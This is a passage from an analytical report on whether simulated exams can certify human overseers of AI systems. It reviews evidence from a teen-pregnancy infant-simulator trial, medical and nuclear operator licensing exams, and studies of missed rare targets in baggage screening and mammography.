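| At least one birth | 97 (8%) | 67 (4%) |
| Abortion as first pregnancy event | 113 (9%) | 101 (6%) |
| Any recorded pregnancy | 210 (17%) | 168 (11%) |

The totals in the last row come from Barclay. They equal the sums of the two rows above, so the researchers counted each girl in only one of those rows.

Most girls in both groups did not become pregnant. After adjusting for differences between the groups, Brinkman and colleagues estimated the relative risk of pregnancy at 1.36 (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 1.67). If 11 in 100 girls would have become pregnant without the programme, about 15 would with it, with a range of 12 to 18 across the confidence interval.

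The result surprised the team, which had expected either a benefit or no effect, Brinkman told Scientific American (*Teen Pregnancy Prevention Program Actually Promotes It*). When early data suggested that the programme was having the opposite of its intended effect, the health service stopped supporting it without waiting for the final figures and gave the dolls to playgroups and nursing homes.

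Some news reports added that the doll made pregnant girls more willing to have the baby. *'Pretend Mommy' program doesn't deter teen pregnancy* (Thompson, 2016) reports that 54% of pregnant girls in the doll group had an abortion, compared with 60% in the other group. These percentages are based on 210 and 168 pregnancies, respectively. In a simple test that ignores the grouping by school, the difference of 6 percentage points has a standard error of 5, so it could easily be due to chance. Brinkman called it only "a trend" in The New Daily's *Why baby doll kids are more likely to become teen parents* (2016).

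### Were the two groups alike to begin with?

The schools agreed to join before they knew which group they would be in, but the girls and their parents gave consent afterwards. In the doll schools, 58% of the 2,177 girls whom nurses approached took part, compared with 45% of 3,510 in the other schools. Brinkman and colleagues write that the doll was itself an incentive. Girls who love babies may have been both keener to sign up for a weekend with a doll and more likely to have a baby early.

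According to Barclay, the girls without dolls came from better-off backgrounds and had more education, which would tend to lower their pregnancy rate. But more of them had drunk alcohol (54% against 39%) and slightly more had already had sex (18% against 15%), which would tend to raise it. Girls in the doll group were more likely to have been responsible for a baby (59% against 52%). Some of these differences may be due to chance, because the researchers did not match schools before randomly assigning them, and 57 schools are few enough for one group to end up richer by luck.

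The researchers adjusted for differences like these. In The Lancet's press release, reproduced in Scimex's *Robot babies increase pregnancy rates in teens* (2016), they report that taking wealth and education into account had no effect on the findings. The direction of the effect stayed the same, but the adjustment lowered the relative risk from about 1.55 in the raw figures to 1.36, removing roughly a third of the excess risk.

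The questionnaire at the start asked about attitudes to teenage pregnancy and parenthood, but the protocol does not list those attitudes among the variables for adjustment. A difference in how much the girls wanted a baby could therefore have remained after adjustment.

If girls in the doll schools had joined the trial at the same rate as girls in the other schools, about 970 would have taken part, so roughly 295 joined because of the doll. If the 970 became pregnant at the same rate as the girls without dolls, they would have had about 104 pregnancies. The other 295 would then need a pregnancy rate of 36% (106 pregnancies) to account for the whole raw gap, or about 27% to account for the adjusted gap. Before the trial, the researchers had used health department figures to predict a rate of 16.8% for girls of this age in these neighbourhoods. It is hard to believe that the doll attracted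 a group with so much higher a risk, though a smaller difference in risk could explain part of the increase.

The doll group's rate, 16.6%, was almost exactly what the researchers had predicted without the programme, while the other group's rate was far lower. This raises a doubt about whether the programme caused the difference. The girls who agreed to be followed without getting a doll may have been unusually cautious. Or volunteers in both groups may have been more cautious than average, as volunteers for such studies often are, and the programme may have raised the doll group's rate back to the expected level. The figures are consistent with both explanations.

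The researchers responded to worries about low participation by pointing out that these programmes are voluntary in Australian schools anyway, so the girls in the trial resemble those who would normally take part. This is a good reason to think the result applies to other volunteers, but it doesn't show that the two groups of volunteers in the trial were alike.

The trial's entry in a public registry, ISRCTN's *The virtual infant parenting program* (2008), was made two years after the last girls finished the programme, when the first medical records had already come in. Late registration can let researchers choose the outcome that suits them. The entry lists births and abortions as separate main outcomes, whereas the published paper combines them as pregnancies. Combining them is unlikely to have produced the result, because births and abortions both rose and the team had hoped both would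 fall.

The evidence that the programme failed is stronger than the evidence that it did harm. The researchers designed the trial to detect a 25% reduction in pregnancies, a relative risk of 0.75. If the programme had achieved that reduction, bias would have had to inflate the doll group's relative risk by about 80% to produce the observed 1.36. If the programme had no effect, a bias of 36% would have been enough, and correcting for a bias of 10% would bring the lower end of the confidence interval down to 1. Harm is still the more likely explanation, but a careful school board could reject the programme without being sure that it caused harm.

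### The manufacturer's objection

Realityworks called the study "junk science". In a statement quoted by Herold, the company said the research had "nothing to do with us, our curriculum or our RealCare Baby infant simulators". Its chief executive, Timm Boettcher, told WNYC's *Sex Ed Study* that the researchers had tested their own "adaptation", and that this did not reflect the company's product or how well it worked. The company had a lot at stake, since it estimated that it held 95% of the market for infant simulators, according to THE Journal's *Robotic Infant Simulators Actually Promote Teen Pregnancy, Study Finds* (2017).

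The statement is wrong about the dolls, because Brinkman and colleagues used the "Original RealCare" model, which Realityworks had released in 1999. They bought the dolls with money from the state lotteries commission, and the company donated baby slings when it heard about the trial. The company did not influence the trial's design, and it may have meant that its newer models were different. Quartz's *Why are these creeptastic dolls making girls want to have their own* still repeated the claim that the researchers had not used Realityworks simulators.

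The objection about the curriculum is stronger. Four sessions of 40 minutes come to less than three hours of teaching, and a longer course might have had a different effect. But although the Perth team shortened the company's programme, they also added material on contraception, the costs of parenthood and support services to its workbook, trained every nurse, and set every doll to the same timetable. They described the trial in advance as a test of such a programme with optimal delivery, which many ordinary schools would probably not match.

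The company could answer its critics by running a trial of its full curriculum that counts pregnancies, but it doesn't seem to have published one. Until somebody publishes such a trial, it is fair to say that nobody knows whether the full course works.

Realityworks (2025) now describes the doll's purpose more broadly, promoting its latest model, RealCare Baby 4, as a way to teach parenting, early childhood and life skills. The Perth result is not evidence against those uses.

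The researchers also tested the doll as part of a package, so the results don't show how much it contributed. The friendly nurse or the film about young mothers could also have mattered. To isolate the doll's effect, researchers would need a third group of schools with the same sessions, workbook and film but no doll.

### Why more girls might have become pregnant

Brinkman thinks the doll may have brought the girls attention. In a 2016 WVTF interview, *Baby Simulator Doesn't Deter Teenage Pregnancies, Study Indicates*, she called it a great attention-seeking device and described how families helped. A girl whose grandmother takes an interest and whose friends want to hold the baby may come away with a pleasant idea of motherhood. This explanation is plausible, but it rests on what staff noticed. According to The New Daily, the researchers did not interview the girls afterwards to find out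 why more of them had become pregnant.

The evidence for *attachment* to the doll is similar. Brinkman recalled that some girls didn't want to give their dolls back. Reactions varied widely, and most girls found the weekend both difficult and enjoyable. The New Daily links this to a 2009 experiment in which undergraduates felt more motivated to care for babies in photographs when the faces had larger eyes and rounder heads. The students were not looking at dolls, and wanting to care for a baby in a photograph is very different from having a baby.

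A third possibility is that girls expect *a real baby to be easier* than the doll. In the American middle school, 37% of sixth graders and 24% of eighth graders agreed with statements to that effect. Kralewski and Stevens-Simon also found that the more a girl had underestimated how hard the doll would be, the more likely she was to say that her own baby would be less trouble. If so, making the doll cry more could defeat its purpose, because the worst weekends would be the easiest to dismiss as unrealistic. An overseer who has had a dreadful day in a simulator could likewise decide that the real system never behaves that way.

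Even this evidence does not explain the trial's result. Many of the American girls held the belief, but their wish to become teenage parents hardly changed. Nobody has shown that girls who hold the belief later have more pregnancies.

Brinkman has also suggested that the experience made girls more confident that they could cope. Her team could check this because they kept the doll's record of each girl's care. If confidence was the cause, pregnancies should have been more common among girls who had done well, or who thought they had. Differences in background would complicate the comparison, but it would still be more informative than impressions from the weekend.

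Some of the other explanations would account for the programme failing to reduce pregnancies, but not for an increase. Brinkman told Thompson that the girls may not have had the doll for long enough. In a comment published alongside the trial, the obstetrician Julie Quinlivan objected that the programme left out boys and came too late for girls whose troubles had started in childhood. Both may be right, but a weekend that is merely too short should leave the pregnancy rate unchanged. Quinlivan also argued that girls who become teenage mothers tend to idealise parenthood and that a doll may feed this. That could explain a rise, but it is also untested.

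### Pregnancy rates and the quality of care

Eight years after the trial's results appeared, Dinh, Lees and colleagues (2024), in *Use of infant simulators as an aid in pregnancy and parenting*, reviewed 32 articles on school programmes with infant simulators and judged the evidence on effectiveness inconclusive. They thought the lack of long-term studies might be the reason. Their scoping review covers parenting education as well as pregnancy prevention, and it maps the research without combining the results into one estimate. The evidence on pregnancy prevention is stronger than "inconclusive" implies, because the Perth trial is far larger than the attitude studies and measured pregnancies rather than attitudes.

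That outcome has little to do with how well anyone looks after a baby. A girl might have scored 95 out of 100 with the doll, had a child at 18 and cared for the child very well. Her score would have accurately predicted her care even though the programme had failed. The trial therefore does not affect the evidence on whether ratings with a doll match ratings with a real baby. The researchers planned to interview girls six months after they gave birth, about topics such as breastfeeding, immunisation and postnatal depression. They did not plan to film the mothers with their babies, which would have allowed a direct comparison with the doll's records.

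The trial matters for certification because it shows that a programme built around a simulation can apparently have the opposite of its intended effect on people's behaviour. Such an effect is also hard to notice. The teenagers in the pilot were enthusiastic and gave encouraging answers, and the problem was discovered only because the health service kept a comparison group and looked at medical records years later.

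If an office put its overseers through a day of staged failures and afterwards asked them whether they found it useful, it would know about as much about the training's effects as the Perth nurses knew about their programme's in 1997. Some overseers might become more watchful, while others might decide they can handle anything and stop opening the refused files.

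## Do simulator scores predict performance at work?

In medicine and nuclear power, people go through staged emergencies before they get a licence. Several research teams in medicine have checked whether the scores match how well people later perform at work. They found anything from a fairly strong link to none, and much of the difference seems to come from how they measured that performance.

### Actors and mannequins in medical exams

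Medical schools began using actors as patients in the 1960s. An actor, called a standardised patient, learns a medical history and a way of behaving and repeats them for every candidate. In 1993, the Medical Council of Canada introduced an exam with standardised patients as a requirement for a licence. *Physician Scores on a National Clinical Skills Examination as Predictors of Complaints* (Tamblyn, Abrahamowicz and colleagues, 2007) describes how the exam worked in the mid-1990s.

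The candidates were mostly in their second or third year after medical school, and each worked through 20 cases. They had five or ten minutes with the actor while a trained doctor filled in a checklist written for that case. They also wrote short answers about diagnosis and treatment, which doctors marked with an answer key. Three or four cases tested communication, such as talking with a terminally ill patient who refuses treatment. Candidates lost marks for being condescending or ignoring what the patient said. The council based the pass mark on what a doctor ought to be able to do, rather than failing a fixed share of candidates. Of 3,424 doctors who went on to practise in Ontario or Quebec, 6.7% had failed on their first attempt.

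In *The role of simulation in high-stakes assessment*, Dupre and Naik (2021) doubt that mannequins that respond to drugs and other treatment belong in a national exam, even though they would let examiners stage a cardiac arrest. Both worked on exams at the Royal College of Physicians and Surgeons of Canada. Exam boards plan cases to test a list of abilities a doctor needs, but mannequins differ between manufacturers, and some hospitals have more of them than others. A candidate who had trained on the exam's model could therefore score higher without being any better with patients. Actors also pose problems because they tire, and a large exam may need several of them to play the same angry relative at once.

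Dupre and Naik would prefer hospitals to use mannequins during training, to assess how trainees handle rare but critical emergencies, such as a patient whom nobody can intubate or ventilate. In a real operating theatre, a senior doctor would probably take over, and nobody would learn what the trainee could have done alone. The simulation results would count alongside many observations of the trainee's ordinary work.

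### How nuclear operators get a licence

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the people who run reactor control rooms. Its *Operator Licensing Examination Standards for Power Reactors* (2021), which took effect in March 2022, require a written exam, a set of individual tasks and a test in a simulated control room.

Either the plant or the NRC writes the scenarios. If the plant writes them, it normally sends an outline to the NRC's chief examiner about 150 days before the exam. The chief examiner can ask for changes, and staff then run every scenario on the simulator to check that it works. NRC examiners always give and grade the test, so a plant that needs more operators cannot pass its own candidates.

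A scenario usually lasts 60 to 90 minutes. Applicants work as a crew through a series of failures. For example, an instrument might fail, then a pump, and then the reactor might start to lose coolant. An applicant for the basic licence takes part in at least two scenarios, in different positions, and must handle at least four equipment failures and two major events. To keep people from rehearsing, the NRC requires each scenario to include at least two events that the plant's last two exams did not use.

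The NRC prefers faults that develop slowly, such as a small leak in a steam generator tube, because examiners learn more from watching a crew follow a worsening problem than from a sudden break. It also tells exam writers not to let a small leak lead to a burst tube every time, or applicants will predict the burst. It discourages long gaps between faults, which can last years at work, because operators "expect something to occur" during an exam and waiting for it puts them under needless stress.

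Each scenario includes at least two *critical tasks*, actions essential to safety. The scenario's writer has to define in advance what counts as failing one. An instruction to start a pump if the pressure falls below 1,400 pounds per square inch is too vague, because an operator who waits until the pressure reaches zero has still obeyed it. Writers cannot make "understanding" a critical task, because nobody can see it. Examiners ask follow-up questions when they suspect an applicant has misunderstood something.

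The examiners grade every applicant individually on competencies such as operating the controls. Each competency has several parts, worth three points each. Examiners usually deduct one point for an ordinary error, two for a significant error, and all three for failing a critical task. An applicant who fails more than one critical task fails the simulator test, and so does anyone whose average for a competency is 1.8 or lower, with some leniency for communication. A mistake counts against the person who made it even if a colleague corrects it in time, because otherwise a weak applicant could pass with a good colleague's help.

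The people who wrote these rules needed detailed knowledge of the job. In its guidance for new types of reactor, the NRC notes that its exam methods are based largely on the work people do at existing plants. Anyone designing an exam for AI overseers would also have to study what overseers do first, and their work probably varies more between employers than control-room work does.

Examiners make mistakes even with detailed rules. The NRC's *NUREG-1021 Revision 12 Effectiveness Review* (2024) looked closely at 14 tests and found two critical tasks that nobody could have failed. For one of them, the deadline was the end of a step in the emergency procedure that the crew could not finish without first doing the task.

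Staff also reviewed the records of all 75 tests given over two years and found 11 failures of critical tasks and 27 significant errors. Over nearly the same period, 883 people sat 74 exams, so there was roughly one critical failure for every 80 applicants. The plants may be sending only very well-prepared people, or the tasks may be too easy.

We could find out by comparing operators' simulator results with their later performance at work. The NRC's review of the simulator test does not do this, because its purpose was to check how examiners were applying the new rules. Elsewhere in the review, staff discuss an event in December 2022, when operators starting up a reactor pulled the control rods out too far and exceeded a limit, but they connect it with basic reactor theory and not with those operators' simulator results. It is unclear whether anyone else has made the comparison. It would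 be difficult because crews share the work and most operators never face a serious accident.

### Pooled results from medicine

Doctors' work is easier to check because they treat patients every day. Reviewers have pooled 33 studies that compared simulator scores with measures taken at work. The studies covered 1,203 people, most of them doctors.

| Measure at work | Studies | Pooled correlation | 95% confidence interval |
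|---|---|---|---|
| What the person did | 27 | 0.51 | 0.38 to 0.62 |
| How long it took | 7 | 0.44 | 0.15 to 0.66 |
| What happened to the patient | 5 | 0.24 | −0.02 to 0.47 |

The first figure is close to the 0.53 correlation between mothers' scores with a doll and with their own child. The correlation with patients' health is lower and could be zero, partly because recovery, like a child's development, depends on much besides the quality of care. In the heating-aid office, an overseer's score would likewise correlate more with whether they open the refused files than with whether the pensioners get their money, which also depends on how fast the software company responds.

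The reviewers concluded that the best of these tests could replace assessment at work for some *procedural* skills. A procedure such as stitching a wound requires much the same movements in a simulator as on a patient. Overseeing an AI system mostly requires judgement, so the 0.51 may overstate how well simulator scores would predict performance at it.

A correlation can also be high because the people tested differ widely in experience. If researchers test first-year trainees together with experienced surgeons, the surgeons will do better in both the simulator and the operating theatre. This will produce a high r even if examiners can't use the score to distinguish one trainee from another, which is what they need it for.

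Researchers very often check simulator tests by comparing the scores of people with different levels of experience. *What counts as validity evidence?* (Cook, Zendejas and colleagues, 2013) reviewed 217 studies of simulator tests in the health professions. In 94% of them, researchers had related the scores to something else, most often to how far along people were in their training. This is weak evidence that a test measures skill, because scores on a quiz about hospital slang would also rise with training. Fewer than 10% of the studies had evidence on whether candidates used the kind of thinking the test was meant to measure, and fewer than 10% had evidence on the test's consequences. Of the 33 pooled studies, only one had evidence on consequences. This is a serious gap, given that a popular programme with dolls was followed by more pregnancies in the Western Australian trial.

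Studies of large licensing exams often don't measure performance at work either. *The impact of large scale licensing examinations in highly developed countries*, a 2016 systematic review, reports that several studies compared licensing exam results with medical school exam results. People who do well in one tend to do well in the other, but that is little evidence of how good they are as doctors.

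### What a correlation buys

Suppose that 200 people take a test for AI overseers. Half of them are competent, meaning they would do the live job well enough, and the examiners pass the 100 with the highest scores. Choosing 100 people at random would pass 50 competent people on average. With the test, the formula introduced earlier, ½ + arcsin(r)/π, gives 56 at r = 0.2, 67 at r = 0.5 and 80 at r = 0.8. Every incompetent person who passes takes the place of a competent one, so at r = 0.5 the test wrongly passes 33 people and wrongly fails 33 others.

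The formula has a geometric explanation. Treat a person's performance at work as a mixture of what the test measures and everything else that matters, such as patience or a decent manager:

performance = r × score + √(1 − r²) × everything else.

Suppose the score and "everything else" are independent and follow the same bell curve, centred on zero. If we plot each candidate with the score on one axis and everything else on the other, the points form a round cloud, with as many candidates in one direction from the centre as in any other. The people who pass fill half of the circle, or 180°. Those who pass and are also competent fill a wedge of 90° + arcsin(r). At r = 0.5 the arcsine is 30°, so the wedge covers 120° of the 180°, which means two thirds of those who pass are competent.

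The calculation depends on the bell curves and on the assumptions that half of the candidates are competent and half pass. If the examiners passed only the top tenth, about 84% of those who passed would be competent at r = 0.5. But out of 1,000 candidates, the examiners would also reject about 416 of the 500 competent ones. Such a strict cutoff could work for an office that needs one overseer, but not for a country that needs thousands.

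The test adds much less when nearly everyone is already competent. Suppose that 90 of 100 candidates are competent and the examiners fail the ten with the lowest scores. At r = 0.5, only about three of the ten who fail will be incompetent. About 92% of those who pass will be competent, compared with 90% without a test. Medicine and nuclear power are probably closer to this case, because candidates reach the exam after long training. AI overseers come to the job from many backgrounds and probably differ more in ability, which would make a test of the same quality more useful.

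### Complaints against Canadian doctors

Tamblyn and colleagues ran the largest comparison of a simulation-based licensing exam with later performance at work. They followed 3,424 doctors in Ontario and Quebec until 2005, through their first 2 to 12 years of practice, and counted the complaints that medical authorities upheld after investigation. There were 696 upheld complaints, and 17% of the doctors had at least one.

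| Score for communication with the actors | Upheld complaints per 100 years of practice |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 4.26 |
| Second quarter | 2.92 |
| Third quarter | 2.68 |
| Highest quarter | 2.51 |

After adjustment for sex, specialty, province and country of training, the complaint rate in the lowest-scoring quarter was 52% higher than in the highest (95% confidence interval 30% to 78%). The other three quarters hardly differed. The exam may have identified poor communicators without distinguishing good ones from very good ones, which would suit a pass-fail test. However, this pattern may be due to chance, because a statistical test found no clear departure from a steady decline in complaints as scores rose.

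The 853 doctors in the lowest quarter had 236 upheld complaints between them, so most of them (at least 617) had none. Refusing all 853 a licence would not have prevented all 236 complaints, because their patients would have gone to other doctors, who also get complaints. Tamblyn and colleagues estimate that the excess complaints in the lowest quarter account for about 10% of all upheld complaints.

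The exam's other scores, for taking a history and examining the patient and for diagnosis and treatment, had no relation to complaints. Those skills may matter less than people think, but complaints may also be a poor measure of them, because patients notice rudeness more easily than a missed heart murmur. Complaints would be a lopsided measure of AI overseers too, since a pensioner wrongly refused heating aid is probably more likely to complain than a household that receives it by mistake.

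Part of a written exam the doctors had taken earlier predicted complaints at least as well as their scores for communicating with the actors. It presented 36 to 40 clinical problems and asked only about decisions where a mistake could harm the patient. Doctors who scored two standard deviations lower on this part had 51% more upheld complaints, compared with 38% more for the same difference in communication scores. The researchers think the written part did well because its writers focused on the points where doctors tend to go wrong, and they suggest choosing the actors' cases in the same way. The communication score still improved the prediction of complaints after the researchers accounted for scores on the written part.

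This is a reason to try a cheap test of AI overseers first. Examiners could print 40 of the heating-aid system's decisions, chosen because overseers have got similar ones wrong, and ask candidates what they would do about each. A realistic simulated office would be worth its cost only if it predicted performance in live work better than the printed test did.

The Canadian study also included 52 licensed doctors who never passed the exam, which was new. Few other studies include such people, because those who fail normally never do the job. Researchers can then compare only those who passed, whose scores differ less, and this tends to make a test look less predictive than it is.

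### Why one scenario is not enough

The communication score came from only three or four conversations, and doctors who did well in one often did poorly in another. A doctor who has worked in a youth clinic may talk easily to a teenager about birth control but struggle to talk to a dying patient. Luck also affects scores. In the heating-aid test, Anna may see the fault clearly in the first file she opens, while Boris has to open ten.

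Test designers describe this with a *reliability* coefficient, which would be 1 if candidates always ranked the same, whichever cases they got. If the results of any two cases correlate at r₁, the reliability of an average over n cases is

n·r₁ / (1 + (n − 1)·r₁).

The Canadian exam's communication score had a reliability of 0.41. With three or four cases, that implies an r₁ of only about 0.17, so performance in one conversation is a poor predictor of performance in the next. The formula gives a reliability of about 0.55 for six cases, 0.71 for twelve and 0.80 for twenty. Tamblyn and colleagues estimate that a pass-fail decision on communication needs about 10 to 14 cases, and report that the council has since added cases.

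Nobody knows r₁ for failures of AI systems. If it were about the same, a test with six staged failures would be too short to certify someone for a job, and twenty failures at an hour each would take half a working week. The medical exam saved time by keeping its cases to a few minutes. Nuclear examiners save time by putting several faults into one scenario, but those faults aren't fully independent, because a crew that misreads the first may then mishandle the rest.

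Short tests tend to be less reliable, so they also understate how closely the skill they measure is related to performance. The observed correlation is roughly the true correlation multiplied by the square root of the test's reliability. If a perfect measure of communication correlated with a criterion at 0.5, a test with a reliability of 0.41 would correlate with it at only 0.32. The skill measured by the Canadian exam may therefore be more closely related to complaints than the figures show.

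### What people can do and what they usually do

Testing someone on more cases gives a more accurate picture of how they behave in an exam. Rethans and colleagues (1991) gave the same doctors the same cases in an exam and in ordinary work to see how much their behavior differed (*Does competence of general practitioners predict their performance?*).

Researchers wrote to 442 general practitioners in the Dutch province of Limburg. Of these, 137 agreed to take part, and the researchers selected 36. Four actors, each presenting a different complaint, consulted each doctor during normal surgery hours. Later the doctors took a test in which other actors presented the same four cases, and the researchers asked the doctors to do their best. After each consultation the actor reported what the doctor had done, and the researchers scored the doctor's actions against national standards for general practice.

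The doctors scored 49% higher in the test than in their own surgeries, averaging 81.8 against 54.7. The correlation between the two scores was −0.04, so doctors who did more in the test did not tend to do more at work. With 36 doctors, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.36 to 0.29, which is consistent with a weak correlation but not with one close to the pooled 0.51.

Time pressure seems to explain much of this result. A doctor with a full waiting room skips questions that probably won't change the treatment, which lowers the doctor's score if it is based on the number of actions taken. When Rethans and colleagues took efficiency and the length of the consultation into account, the correlation rose from −0.04 to 0.45. Doctors who got a lot done in the time available in the test tended to do so at work as well. Part of this correlation may only reflect that some doctors are quick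 everywhere, but it is still far more useful to an examiner than the original one.

Rethans and colleagues distinguish *competence*, what a doctor is able to do, from *performance*, what the doctor does in daily practice. A competent person can still perform poorly. Boris might open every suspicious file during an exam, and then on a Friday afternoon, with 300 letters waiting, send them all out unread. He already knows what to do, so another course would not help him, but a shorter queue might.

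A low simulator score is probably more informative than a high one. Someone who cannot find a fault when rested, warned and trying hard is unlikely to find it at work when tired and not expecting one, but someone who finds it in the exam may still not look for it at work. An exam is therefore much better at screening out people who lack the skill than at identifying those who will use it.

This may also help explain why the pooled correlation was so much higher. Senior doctors are often in the room when they assess a trainee's operation. The trainee then takes extra care both in the simulator and at work, so the two scores agree better than they would if nobody were watching. The actors in Limburg saw something much closer to ordinary practice. Any doctor who recognised one of them would probably have been more thorough than usual, so the real gap may be larger than 49%.

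In the American study *Development and evaluation of a technology-enhanced simulation to measure physician decision making*, Mohan, Switzer and colleagues (2026) compared doctors' decisions in a simulator with the records of their own patients. The participants were emergency doctors at hospitals without a trauma centre, who have to decide which injured patients to send to one. In a 45-minute online simulation, each doctor could see up to 26 injured patients, half of them severely hurt, and ten other patients included as a distraction. For 38 of the doctors, the researchers also had hospital records from the previous three to four years.

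In the simulator, the doctors transferred 84% of the severely injured patients and 37% of those with minor injuries. At work, a typical doctor saw nine severely injured patients a year and transferred two (roughly 22%), and saw 579 with minor injuries and transferred 15 (roughly 3%). These rates give a d′ (a measure of how well people tell two kinds of case apart) of about 1.3 in the simulator and 1.2 at work. As a group, the doctors could tell severe injuries from minor ones about equally well in both places, but they were much more willing to transfer a patient in the simulator.

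The simulator was less successful at ranking individual doctors. Across all 38, the ability to tell severe from minor injuries in the simulator did not correlate with the same ability at work. Among doctors who saw at least ten severely injured patients a year, the correlation was 0.46 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.76). Among the others it was −0.26, but the interval (−0.87 to 0.50) is too wide to support a conclusion. A doctor who sees five severely injured patients a year makes too few decisions to be judged reliably, so the problem may be the measure of performance at work rather than the simulator test. The study was also smaller than planned.

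Doctors' readiness to transfer patients in the simulator did not clearly correlate with their readiness at work either (0.22, with an interval from −0.12 to 0.51), even among the doctors with many severely injured patients. The researchers suspect that they made the decision too easy, because they had removed much of the effort of a real transfer to keep the simulation fast. Severe injuries were also far more common in the simulator than at work, which may have changed the doctors' decisions.

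A longer or more lifelike test would probably not have solved this. The doctors' decisions were already consistent across similar cases, with reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.86, and almost everyone interviewed found the simulation realistic. Mohan and colleagues conclude that the simulation can help develop training but cannot yet replace assessment at work.

An exam for AI overseers could easily have the same flaw. In a simulated benefits office, a candidate can halt the system and lose nothing, but in a real one, halting it delays everyone's payments, and the overseer has to explain the decision to a manager who may be annoyed if it was a false alarm. Unless the exam includes some of these consequences, examiners may learn how well a candidate spots faults but not whether the candidate would be willing to halt a real system.

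## Rare failures and long watches

In the American simulator for emergency doctors, severe injuries were far more common than in the doctors' real work. Failures would likewise be more common in an exam for AI overseers than on the job, because examiners would have to fit many of them into one afternoon. Psychologists have studied how people perform when their target is rare, mostly in people searching X-ray images for weapons or tumours.

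### Ability and threshold

Every case arouses some suspicion in an overseer. Failures usually arouse more than normal cases, but a genuine pension of 4,000 euros a month looks odder than a wrong figure of 1,400. *Ability*, which d′ measures, is how well a person's suspicion separates failures from normal cases. The *threshold* is the level of suspicion at which the person raises the alarm. In the heating-aid test, Boris had about the same ability as Anna but a lower threshold.

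Suppose that Clara, a much better overseer than either, has a hit rate of 90% and a false-alarm rate of 1%. In an exam with 100 failures and 100 normal cases, she raises 90 true alarms and one false one, so about 99% of her alarms are real. At work, her ability and threshold are the same, but only one case in 10,000 is a failure. For every 10,000 cases, she raises about 100 false alarms and, on average, 0.9 true ones, so under 1% of her alarms are real.

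Clara probably wouldn't keep this up for long. Every false alarm costs her time, and colleagues who have checked 100 of them for nothing will stop hurrying to check the next. She will want to be surer before she speaks up. With her ability unchanged, a higher threshold has these effects:

| False-alarm rate | Hit rate | False alarms per 10,000 cases | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
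| 1% | 90% | 100 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 70% | 10 | 7% |
| 0.01% | 46% | 1 | 31% |

Raising the threshold can be sensible. If a share *p* of cases are failures, an alarm is worth raising when the evidence is at least

(1 − p)/p × (cost of a false alarm)/(cost of a miss)

times as likely to come from a failure as from a normal case. When half the cases are failures and both mistakes cost the same, this number is 1. When one case in 10,000 is a failure, it is 9,999. If a miss does 100 times as much harm as a false alarm, it falls to about 100, which puts Clara in the middle row of the table. She would be weighing the costs correctly and would still miss three failures in ten.

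The table is based on the assumption that suspicion varies as much among failures as among normal cases. Among baggage screeners, it seems to vary more for bags that contain a threat than for bags that don't. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, tested 71 professional screeners twice, once with threats in half the bags and once with threats in one in eight. If Clara's suspicion followed the pattern found there, her hit rate would fall to 78% and then 65%, rather than to 70% and then 46%.

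The same pattern makes d′ misleading. By the usual formula, the screeners' d′ was higher when threats were rarer, even though they also worked faster. Buser considers a real improvement in ability implausible and recommends a corrected measure, d<sub>a</sub>. An examiner who compared d′ in the exam with d′ at work could think someone had become more skilled when they had only raised their threshold for reporting a problem.

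### Miss rates when targets are rare

People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which is called the *prevalence effect*. In an experiment published in 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner had volunteers look for tools among overlapping objects in pictures that resembled X-rays of luggage. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when one picture in 100 did, as Fleck and Mitroff recount in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*.

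Professional training does not seem to prevent this effect. Wolfe and other colleagues later found a similar one in newly trained airport screeners, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*, a 2016 review from Wolfe's group.

*If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013) comes closest to the comparison a certificate needs, between test results and performance at work. Radiologists read 100 mammograms as a test, 50 of them with cancer. With the radiologists' consent, the researchers also slipped the same mammograms into a hospital's normal work over many months. In ordinary breast screening, only three or four women in 1,000 have cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in the 100 mammograms when they read them during normal work, more than twice the share they missed in the test. They also raised somewhat fewer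 false alarms.

Rarity may not explain the whole gap, since the Dutch general practitioners also did less at work than in an exam, even with the same cases. For a certificate, the size of the gap matters more than its cause. Anyone relying on the test would have expected fewer than half the misses that occurred in the clinic.

Overseers may have an even harder task, because each kind of failure can be far rarer than failures in general. Mitroff and Biggs analysed about 200 million searches in Airport Scanner, a mobile game about checking luggage, and found that players were most likely to miss the rarest items, as the Association for Psychological Science reports in *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players risk nothing by missing a virtual knife, so the game is weak evidence of how often professionals miss things, but no laboratory could collect so many searches.

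### Hasty fingers, higher thresholds and early exits

Fleck and Mitroff suspected that many of the volunteers had seen the tool but pressed the wrong key, because after dozens of pictures without a target they answered "no" before they could stop themselves. The researchers had 20 young adults search 1,400 pictures each and let half of the participants take back their previous answer.

| Searchers | Missed when 50% of images had a target | Missed at 10% | Missed at 2% or less |
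|---|---|---|---|
| Wolfe's volunteers | 7% | not tested | 30% |
| Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers, no corrections | 10% | 19% | 31% |
| Fleck and Mitroff's volunteers, corrections allowed | 4% | 10% | 10% |
| Radiologists | under 15% | not tested | 30% |

Corrections clearly helped, and any live system should let overseers reverse a decision they have just made. Fleck and Mitroff also concluded that rarity has no effect when people can correct themselves, but their data are too limited to support that. With corrections, the miss rate still rose from 4% to 10%, and a group of ten people is too small to show that such a rise is due to chance.

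They also argued that radiologists, who spend 30 to 90 seconds on an image, should not make errors from haste, and cited a 2003 laboratory study in which rarity had no significant effect on radiologists. The later results from the clinic count against this, because radiologists there had plenty of time to look and still missed far more cancers when cancer was rare.

Most researchers think people raise their threshold when targets are rare. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. People's thresholds were 1.8 standard deviations higher when targets were rare (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1), but their ability hardly differed (0.13, interval −0.11 to 0.37). Professionals did not differ reliably from novices. The smaller studies tended to find larger shifts, which suggests that some weak results went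 unpublished, so 1.8 is probably too high. Most of the experiments had targets in 2% to 5% of images, and few went below 1%, though AI failures may well be that rare.

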